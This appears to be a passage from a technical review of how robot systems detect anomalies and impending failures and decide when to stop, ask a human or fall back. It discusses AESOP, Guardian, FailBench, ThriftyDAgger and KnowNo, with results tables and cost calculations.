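The results look very different when we count failures instead of lookalikes.

| Extra object | Outcome | Rollouts | Flagged by the language model | Flagged by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike | Failure | 136 | 113 | 70 |
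| Lookalike | Success | 114 | 103 | 57 |
| Other | Failure | 114 | 17 | 33 |
| Other | Success | 136 | 22 | 27 |
| All | Failure | 250 | 130 | 103 |
| All | Success | 250 | 125 | 84 |

The language model flagged 52 percent of the failures and 50 percent of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.51. The autoencoder reached 0.54, so neither was much better than chance.

Part of the reason is the prompt, which instructed the language model to flag any resemblance just in case. More fundamentally, the model could identify objects that might confuse a robot but had no information about which ones confused this policy. The policy also failed in about 30 percent of rollouts with no extra object, sometimes by repeatedly reaching for an empty part of the table, and a language model cannot predict that kind of failure from common sense. Elhafsi and colleagues suggest telling the language model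 what the robot can and cannot do, for instance by training it on the robot's data.

### How AESOP gives a slow model time to answer

A large language model is too slow to check every image from a fast-moving robot. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a three-part system that therefore queries the model only when a faster check finds something unusual.

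The fast check compares the current scene with past ones. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into an embedding e_t. AESOP compares this with the embeddings e_i of scenes from normal operation. In its simplest form, the score is

s = −max_i (e_i · e_t) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_t‖),

which is the cosine similarity to the most similar past scene, with a minus sign so that unfamiliar scenes score higher. To set the threshold, AESOP scores each past scene against all the others and takes the value that 95 percent of them do not exceed. Suppose this gives −0.90. If the airliner has a similarity of 0.84 to the nearest past scene and the burning roof 0.82, both exceed the threshold, and the small difference between them has nothing to do with danger.

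For the slow judgment, a larger language model then receives the description, the drone's task and a numbered list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field or in a parking lot. It outputs 0 to continue or the number of a fallback.

Meanwhile, a planner keeps the fallbacks within reach. It uses model predictive control, which means it plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It computes a route to the goal and a route to each available fallback. The fallback routes must be identical for the first K seconds, where K is the longest time the language model may take to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch, usually slowing down. When the answer arrives, the drone can branch off to the chosen fallback or continue to its goal.

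Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues prove that the drone then reaches the chosen fallback within roughly the planning horizon. The proof assumes that the language model's answer arrives within K seconds, that the planner's model of the drone's motion is correct, and that the drone can stay safely in each fallback area. It guarantees only that at least one fallback is within reach when the alarm goes off, so the language model may have no alternatives to choose from.

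### How good the judgments were

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues tested the slow judgment on written scenes for an imaginary air taxi. Every scene contained something unusual, and the language model had to decide whether to continue or fall back. For example, an airliner on a known flight path was harmless, but a fighter jet was not. The table gives percentages.

| Language model | Hazards that led to a fallback | Harmless anomalies that led to a fallback |
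|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5 with written reasoning | 82 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 6 |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 89 | 10 |

These results are from 2024, but they show what the second stage adds. Suppose the fast check flags 100 unusual scenes and ten of them are hazardous. A robot that fell back every time would be right in ten cases. With GPT-4 and written reasoning, it would fall back about 18 times, be right in about nine of those cases, and miss about one hazard.

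The fast check was more accurate than GPT-4 when the task was only to say whether an air-taxi scene was unusual. It used MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters, and was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4 with written reasoning. MPNet had an advantage because the check compared each scene with the taxi's past scenes, which were too numerous to fit into GPT-4's prompt.

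Each of these scenes was a list of at most three objects, already written in words. A real camera image has to pass through an object detector first, a step that Elhafsi and colleagues had found to be the main source of error.

### How long the drone can wait

In 500 simulated flights with a hazard that appeared at a random moment, AESOP's planner always got the drone to the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that also kept fallback routes but ignored the delay in the language model's answer succeeded in 23 percent of flights, and one that looked for a route only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15 percent. These figures measure whether the drone could reach the chosen fallback, not whether the language model had chosen the right one.

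GPT-4 with written reasoning made the best judgments, but it was far too slow for the planner that Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues tested. It took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer in a separate timing test, while the simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds. The drone averaged 2.5 meters per second in one simulated flight. At that speed, it would travel less than 4 meters in 1.5 seconds and about 47 meters in 18.9 seconds. The planner also has to look further ahead than the language model's delay, and its horizon was only 4 seconds.

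On a real drone, they used GPT-3.5 with written reasoning instead. It took 3.1 seconds on average, and they set K to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95 percent of 500 trial queries. They limited the drone to 1 meter per second. When another drone stood on its landing box, it diverted to a second box, and when both boxes were occupied, it went to a holding area. When the fast check flagged an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, the drone slowed down, received permission to continue and landed as planned. No answer came late, but about one in 20 can be expected to, and Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues leave open what the drone should do then. In the air-taxi test, this faster model missed 18 percent of hazards and reacted to 28 percent of harmless anomalies.

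A follow-up, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), uses a model that handles images and text to identify fallback goals and likely dangers during normal operation. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot can then plan a path without waiting for a long answer from the model.

### Hazards that never reach the language model

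The language model in AESOP judges only what the fast check flags. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues measured how much this check misses on the earlier study's simulated drives, in which every anomaly required the car to react. The text-based checks received correct lists of objects. The table gives percentages.

| Fast check | Hazards flagged | Ordinary scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet, text | 69 | 5 |
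| Mistral (7 billion parameters), text | 95 | 5 |
| CLIP, images | 86 | 5 |
| Mistral, text, on unfamiliar routes | 96 | 19 |
| CLIP, images, on unfamiliar routes | 99 | 57 |

MPNet, which ran on the real drone, missed 31 percent of the hazards. If GPT-4 then recognized 89 percent of the hazards MPNet caught, the system would respond to about 61 percent of all hazards. This figure is rough because the two rates come from different tests. Mistral missed far fewer hazards but took about 0.3 seconds per scene, ten times as long as MPNet.

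The last two rows show an advantage of comparing descriptions instead of images. CLIP raised false alarms in more than half of the ordinary scenes on roads absent from its past scenes, because its embedding also reflects how a place looks. A written description leaves out most of that appearance. It would also leave out harmless visual changes such as a dimmer lamp, but it might omit that a nut is tilted by a few degrees.

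However good the embeddings are, failures that begin in familiar scenes never reach the language model either.

### Do newer models still confuse strange with dangerous?

Vision-language models have since removed the need for a separate object detector because they take images directly. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 610 artificially generated images of places such as construction sites and disaster areas. Each image was safe, unusual but harmless, hazardous but not unusual, or both unusual and hazardous. The models received definitions of "hazard" and "anomaly" and judged the two separately. Some tests also included four worked examples.

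| Model and prompt | Hazardous images flagged (%) | Hazard flags that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, definitions only | 95 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 90 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, definitions only | 89 | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with examples | 88 | 82 |

Indukuri and colleagues used equal numbers of images from the four groups, so half were hazardous. We can therefore calculate that Gemini 3 Flash with examples called about 19 percent of the non-hazardous images hazardous, and GPT-4.1 without examples about 43 percent. In one image from another dataset, a model mistook ketchup on a person for blood. Even the best combination got 23 percent of all labels wrong when the researchers counted both judgments.

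These error rates are no lower than GPT-4's in the air-taxi test, but the tests differ too much to show whether models have improved. Many of the new images were deliberately borderline, and a few non-experts supplied the labels. Models tended to do slightly worse with a written paragraph about the image than with the image itself, which supports giving them the image. Separating the two questions also seems to help. On an existing set of safe and dangerous images, the prompt with definitions was significantly more accurate than an earlier prompt that covered only whether the scene was dangerous.

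None of the images involved a robot with a task, and an anomaly can matter without being dangerous. For example, a second nut of the wrong size beside the peg endangers no one, but the robot may pick it up and fail.

### Checking whether the robot has failed

Vision-language models can also be used without a novelty check. The system sends the model images at fixed points, for example after each step of the task, and prompts it to judge whether the step succeeded. Sentinel similarly uses a model to check video during a rollout. This approach can catch a failure in a familiar scene, but only once the failure is visible.

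*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) trained a model for this purpose on simulated failures. It created the failures by altering successful demonstrations in seven ways, such as leaving the gripper open, loosening its grip halfway or sending it to the wrong object. This produced 49,000 image-and-question pairs, each with an answer that explained the failure. On RoboFail, a set of recordings from a real robot arm, the model correctly judged success or failure in 64 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for GPT-4o with five examples.

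*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) argues that a fixed list of failure types limits what such a model can learn. Duan and colleagues, who developed AHA, note that its explanations stay close to the failures in its training data.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, added failures built from real recordings. They kept the images of a successful step but changed the instruction so that it no longer matched, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened. Their model, Guardian, compares images from before and after each step. It was right in 86 percent of RoboFail's cases, and GPT-4o in 80 percent. GPT-4o had reached only 57 percent in the test by Duan and colleagues, so the setup matters a great deal. One possible reason for the gap is that Duan and colleagues combined all camera views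 into one picture. When Pacaud and colleagues did this with their own model, its accuracy on execution failures fell from 83 to 74 percent.

Speed has improved as well. A version of Guardian that answers directly takes 0.68 seconds on a data-center processor. A version that writes out its reasoning takes 4.3 seconds and is about two percentage points more accurate at judging execution. Both are much faster than GPT-4 was in the AESOP timing test.

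Pacaud and colleagues then used the checker to control retries on a real arm. The tasks were putting food in a box, arranging fruit and stacking cups. In half the attempts, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot was working. The table gives totals across the three tasks.

| Checker | Undisturbed attempts completed, out of 60 | Disturbed attempts completed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
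| General model without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Same model after failure training, direct answers | 41 | 33 |
| Guardian, with written reasoning | 44 | 38 |

The checker that wasn't trained on failures helped a lot when something had gone wrong but seemed to do harm when nothing had. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the harm to the checker judging success poorly, although a difference of six attempts could be chance. False alarms add up when a task has many steps. If a checker wrongly rejects 15 percent of correct steps, only 38 percent of flawless six-step attempts finish uninterrupted. In *PLanAR* (2026), a real robot that relied on GPT-5.2 alone almost never completed a sorting task, mainly because the model misjudged whether the robot's actions had worked.

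### Results across many robots

A broader test was less favorable to specialized checkers. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 finished attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each had succeeded. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, without anyone staging them or editing the recording. The table gives balanced accuracy for four of the models.

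| Model | Average over sources | Guardian's edited recordings | Guardian's own robot arm | Precise assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

Guardian was the best of all 13 models on recordings edited in the same way as its training data, but it did worse than the general models elsewhere. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialized models with the general model each was built from, and all five did worse. A checker may partly learn to recognize how researchers constructed the failures, which does not help it detect failures that occur naturally, such as a nut slipping.

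General models have improved on this task, from 0.69 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for Gemini 3 Flash on the same recordings. Gemma 4, which anyone can download and run locally, scores almost as high. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Precise assembly remained difficult for every model. The models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, but were close to chance when it depended on whether two parts were touching or fully joined. The nut task requires both kinds of judgment. A nut left on the table should be easy to recognize as a failure, but one caught at an angle on top of the peg may look like a success. When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, and longer reasoning did not correct this. Indukuri and colleagues found the opposite bias, with models calling too many scenes dangerous.

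Navasardyan and colleagues got a small improvement by cropping the images to the area that decides the outcome. Cropping raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points, correcting 223 wrong answers but making 160 right answers wrong. Four of the 14 sources also recorded force or sound, which might reveal whether a part is in place, but the models received only images and the instruction.

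## Which signal should make a robot stop or ask for help?

A robot should stop or ask for help when the probability of failure is high enough to justify the interruption. A failure predictor estimates that probability, while a novelty score does not. Novelty is still useful as an additional trigger when the failure estimate is unreliable or a mistake would be irreversible.

### Weighing the costs

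Let p be the probability that the rollout will fail if the robot continues, L the loss that asking would avoid in that case, and c the cost of asking. The robot should ask when

p × L > c,

which means when p exceeds c/L. In the nut task, suppose a call to the operator costs one minute of work and a dropped nut costs five. The robot should then ask when the probability of failure exceeds 20 percent. If it were carrying a glass worth 50 minutes of work, it should ask at 2 percent.

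The loss avoided by asking can be much smaller than the total loss from the failure. If the lead time is so short that the operator can save only half of the nuts, L falls from 5 to 2.5 minutes and the threshold rises to 40 percent. If it is too late to save the nut, L is zero and asking achieves nothing, even when failure is certain.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) found a similar problem with software agents built on language models. The signal that best detected their failures also fired in successful runs, and it was not the best guide to when to intervene. The paper's method therefore estimates at each step how much an intervention would help, and limits how often it disturbs successful runs.

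Asking for help delays the robot, takes the operator's time and can spoil a run that was going well. The operator may also have to put other work aside, so the same request does more harm when another robot needs help.

The rule leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Suppose L is 10 minutes, c is one minute and p is 15 percent. Asking now has an expected gain of 0.15 × 10 − 1 = 0.5 minutes. Suppose also that in one second p has a one-in-four chance of rising to 60 percent and will otherwise fall to zero. Waiting, and asking only if p rises, has an expected gain of 0.25 × (0.6 × 10 − 1) = 1.25 minutes. But if the delay halves the loss that help can avoid, the expected gain from waiting drops to 0.25 × (0.6 × 5 − 1) = 0.5 minutes, the same as asking now.

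A novelty score by itself gives none of the three quantities. An engineer could estimate p from how often past rollouts with similar scores failed, but this requires recorded failures and works only while conditions stay similar. In the SmolVLA tests described earlier, new lighting and a moved camera both set off novelty alarms in most rollouts, but the policy failed in 40 percent of rollouts with new lighting and 66 percent with a moved camera.

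### What happens when failures are rare

In tests by Römer and colleagues, FIPER, which raises an alarm only when it detects both novelty and scattered plans, had a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.91 and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.65. If a policy succeeded in 90 of 100 runs, FIPER would catch about nine of the ten failures at those rates and stop about 32 of the 90 good runs. The novelty score PCA-kmeans had a TNR of 0.24 and a balanced accuracy of 0.61, which implies a TPR of about 0.98. It would catch nearly all the failures but stop about 68 good runs.

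The table shows how the results change with the policy's success rate. The last column gives the smallest ratio of L to c at which the monitor is better than no monitor, assuming c is the same for every alarm.

| Successes per 100 runs | Monitor | Failures caught | Good runs stopped | Correct alarms (%) | Break-even L/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | FIPER | 45.5 | 17.5 | 72 | 1.4 |
| 50 | PCA-kmeans | 49.0 | 38.0 | 56 | 1.8 |
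| 90 | FIPER | 9.1 | 31.5 | 22 | 4.5 |
| 90 | PCA-kmeans | 9.8 | 68.4 | 13 | 8.0 |
| 99 | FIPER | 0.9 | 34.7 | 3 | 39 |
| 99 | PCA-kmeans | 1.0 | 75.2 | 1 | 78 |

If a robot succeeds in 90 percent of its runs, switching from FIPER to PCA-kmeans would catch 0.7 more failures per 100 runs but cause about 38 more alarms. The switch is worthwhile only if avoiding one failure is worth tolerating more than 50 extra alarms, which might be true for a robot performing surgery but not for one that could drop a nut.

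The time it takes to handle alarms also limits how many robots one operator can supervise. If each robot starts a run every minute and each alarm takes half a minute to handle, one operator could supervise four robots with FIPER but only two with PCA-kmeans.

These rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Römer and colleagues changed the scenes to cause failures, and their policies succeeded in 29 to 67 percent of rollouts in those scenes. The policies that Park and colleagues tested succeeded in 40 to 84 percent. In ordinary use, more of the successes would come from familiar scenes, so the TNR might be higher, but the failures might be subtler, which would lower the TPR. An engineer would have to measure both rates in the conditions where the robot will work.

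### ThriftyDAgger asks when a state is novel or risky

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks a supervisor for help when it either predicts failure or encounters an unfamiliar observation. The supervisor's corrections then become training data for the policy.

Hoque and colleagues measure novelty by training five versions of the policy on different random samples of the supervisor's data and computing how much their actions vary, as HG-DAgger does to measure doubt. A new tablecloth would not raise the measured novelty if all five versions still chose the same action.

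Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q estimates the probability of eventually completing the task after action a in state s. Training pushes Q(s, a) toward 1 if s is a goal state, and otherwise toward

γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The discount γ is 0.9999, so certain success 100 steps away still counts as 0.99. Q learns from the robot's own attempts as well as from the supervisor's actions.

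Each trigger catches cases the other can miss. Lowering a ring onto a cylinder may be familiar but still require more precision than the policy has, so risk can be high when novelty is low. In a state unlike the training data, Q may be wrong, so the robot asks for help based on novelty alone.

The supervisor sets a budget for help requests, such as 1 percent of time steps. Each threshold is then the score that only 1 percent of previously visited states exceed. This controls the supervisor's workload but does not account for how serious a failure would be. Even a policy that almost never fails would still request help in roughly the riskiest 1 percent of its states.

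In *ASkDAgger*, Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) criticize query rates that ignore how well the robot performs. When their robot asks for help, it shows the supervisor its planned action, which the supervisor approves or rejects. These answers show how often the robot is right at each level of uncertainty. The method then adjusts the uncertainty threshold for asking to maintain a chosen true-positive rate, true-negative rate or minimum success rate. It suits choices between skills such as grasping and inserting, because a person cannot approve every small movement.

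Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated task similar to the nut example, in which a robot had to put a ring over a cylinder. Every method except behavior cloning started with 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps with help available. A block-stacking task used a similar procedure. The table shows successful attempts after training.

| Method | Trigger for help | Ring, no help (of 100) | Ring, with help (of 20) | Blocks, no help (of 100) |
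|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | None | 24 | Not tested | 5 |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement with the supervisor | 24 | 17 | 3 |
| LazyDAgger | The same, with longer interventions | 48 | 11 | 40 |
| HG-DAgger | The supervisor's own judgment | 57 | 20 | 56 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | Novelty alone | 49 | 18 | 31 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | Risk alone | 49 | 12 | 8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 | 20 | 52 |

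Using both triggers worked better than using either alone. Novelty alone also did better than risk alone when help was available, but with 20 attempts each, that difference could be due to chance. Over those 20 attempts, the robot asked for help 12 times with the risk trigger, 30 times with the novelty trigger, and 27 times with both.

The results without help reflect more than the quality of the triggers, because the methods also collected different amounts of training data. On the ring task, the supervisor supplied about 4,150 corrective actions with ThriftyDAgger (both triggers), 2,560 with risk alone, 940 with novelty alone and 1,710 with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's policy may have been better partly because it had more corrections to learn from.

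Whether those corrections cost more than HG-DAgger's depends on how disruptive each interruption is. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

burden = C × (d + I),

where C is the number of interventions per attempt, d is the delay in switching control to the supervisor and back, and I is the number of actions per intervention. In successful training attempts on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions, while HG-DAgger averaged 1.49 and 20.3. ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if each switch costs more than about 38 steps. The formula does not count the constant watching that HG-DAgger requires.

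In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. They also played a card-matching game between calls for help when using ThriftyDAgger, SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger. They had no time for the game with HG-DAgger.

| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Average robot waiting time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game | Not measured |
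| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

Unnecessary requests for help took participants' attention from other work in the study. With SafeDAgger, participants could make little progress in the game and felt that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations. When several robots asked at once, some had to wait, so one robot's false alarm could delay help for another.

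Hoque and colleagues also used a real surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10 and behavior cloning's in none. With help available, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded every time and needed six interventions each.

### Asking what the user wants

Sometimes a robot needs a clearer instruction even when the objects in front of it are familiar. If a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, picking the wrong bowl could start a fire.

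*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask such questions. A language model lists four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here" and gives each option a confidence. KnowNo keeps every option above a cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. With a cutoff of 0.2, the robot would ask if the plastic bowl had a confidence of 0.70 and the metal one 0.25, but would choose the plastic bowl without asking if the confidences were 0.90 and 0.06.

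KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set the cutoff from 400 scenarios with known correct answers. In new scenarios of the same kind, the options it keeps include the correct one with a chosen probability. The table shows results in percent for two real robots, where the target was 75 percent for sorting toy food and 85 percent for the kitchen tasks. The baseline adds options until their total confidence reaches a set level.

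| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | No questions | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Sorting toy food | Baseline | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Kitchen tasks | No questions | 62 | 51 | 0 |
| Kitchen tasks | Baseline | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |

In 100 sorting trials, KnowNo would ask questions in 92 and produce 36 more successes than a robot that never asked. Asking is worthwhile if a failed trial is more than about 2.6 times as bad as having to answer the questions in one trial. The user chooses a target success rate, and the robot asks as often as necessary to reach it. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, KnowNo still met its target in the kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86 percent of them.

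The kitchen robot had a correct plan in 87 percent of trials but completed only 76 percent of its tasks. A robot can choose the right bowl and still drop it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the robot can carry out the chosen step.

### Choosing between a question and a takeover

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, extend this approach to check whether the policy can do what the user wants. Their method works as follows:

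1. The policy samples ten possible action sequences.
2. A world model predicts the images that would follow each one.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words.
4. Another vision-language model estimates how likely each outcome is to match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.
5. Conformal prediction sets a cutoff for which options to keep.

If one outcome remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over, and the correction helps train the policy.

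A vision-language model can be too confident when all the sampled actions lead to the same outcome. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten sampled action sequences put it in the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues first prompt the model to list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is. If the model gives a 10 percent chance that the user is left-handed, the option "none of the above" also gets about 10 percent. The robot would ask for help if the cutoff were lower than that.

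They compared their method with HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger, which calls for help when several versions of a policy disagree. ThriftyDAgger's novelty score is also based on this disagreement. The table gives human intervention steps as a percentage of each rollout's length.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin, real | 6 | 10 | 16 |
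| Inserting a block, real | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| Putting the square nut on the peg, simulated | 5.8 | 20 | 27 |

Disagreement between policies is a poor reason to ask for help when several actions would work. The handle faced left in half of the nut demonstrations and right in the other half, so policies could disagree about which way to turn the nut even if both ways would succeed. But the comparison counts a question as one intervention step, so the new method's advantage would shrink if answering took longer.

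When the instructions for the cup task were ambiguous, a version without calibration took a wrong action in eight of 20 trials. The calibrated method took a wrong action in two, succeeded in 13 and correctly asked for a takeover in five. After the policy learned from takeovers, it no longer asked for them. It succeeded in 16 trials but took a wrong action in four.

The guarantee assumes that the predicted images and their descriptions are correct. The method also checks the plan only two or three times per task, so it cannot react to a nut that slips between checks. For the nut task, the world model needed 480 rollouts of the policy in addition to the demonstrations, so it was not available when the policy was first run.

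### When novelty is reason enough

A novelty detector needs no failure data, so an engineer can install one before the policy has failed. It can also raise an alarm at the first frame, as in the nut rollout with the knocked camera. A failure predictor may need some movement before it can raise one.

These advantages matter most when a mistake is irreversible and a stop causes little delay. If a stop takes one minute and a failure would destroy equipment worth 1,000 minutes of work, the robot should stop when the probability of failure exceeds 0.1 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the probability is lower than that, engineers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure under the same conditions, which nobody has for a scene the robot has never encountered.

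Theoretical work also supports asking for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help when a mistake could be irreparable. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

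*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also try to earn high rewards. The agent applies what it has learned in one state to similar states. It has nothing to transfer to a state unlike any it knows, so it has a reason to ask for help there. The theorems do not settle how to measure similarity between camera images, where a harmless change of light can make two images look very different.

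The robot will ask fewer questions over time only if it learns from the answers. If its novelty detector used fixed reference data, the robot would ask about the same new tablecloth every day. If the operator could mark the tablecloth as harmless and add it to the reference data, the robot would ask only once or a few times.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) offers a benchmark for a harder case, in which an agent trains without access to an expert and must then decide when to hand over control in changed environments.

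### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping can cause harm too. A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in the air, and a car that brakes suddenly may cause a collision. In such cases, the robot should choose the available response with the lowest expected loss. The table uses made-up losses for a drone, where p is the probability that the flight will fail if the drone continues.

| Response | Cost if the flight would have succeeded | Cost if it would have failed | Expected cost, p = 1% | Expected cost, p = 5% | Expected cost, p = 80% |
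|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 80.0 |
| Slow down near a landing site | 2 | 20 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 16.4 |
| Land at once | 10 | 12 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 11.6 |

The drone should continue if its chance of failure is 1 percent, slow down if it is 5 percent and land if it is 80 percent. A novelty alarm alone is not enough to choose between these responses, because an unfamiliar scene could correspond to any of the three probabilities. AESOP, the system from Sinha and colleagues, keeps a fallback available so that it has time to make a better judgment.
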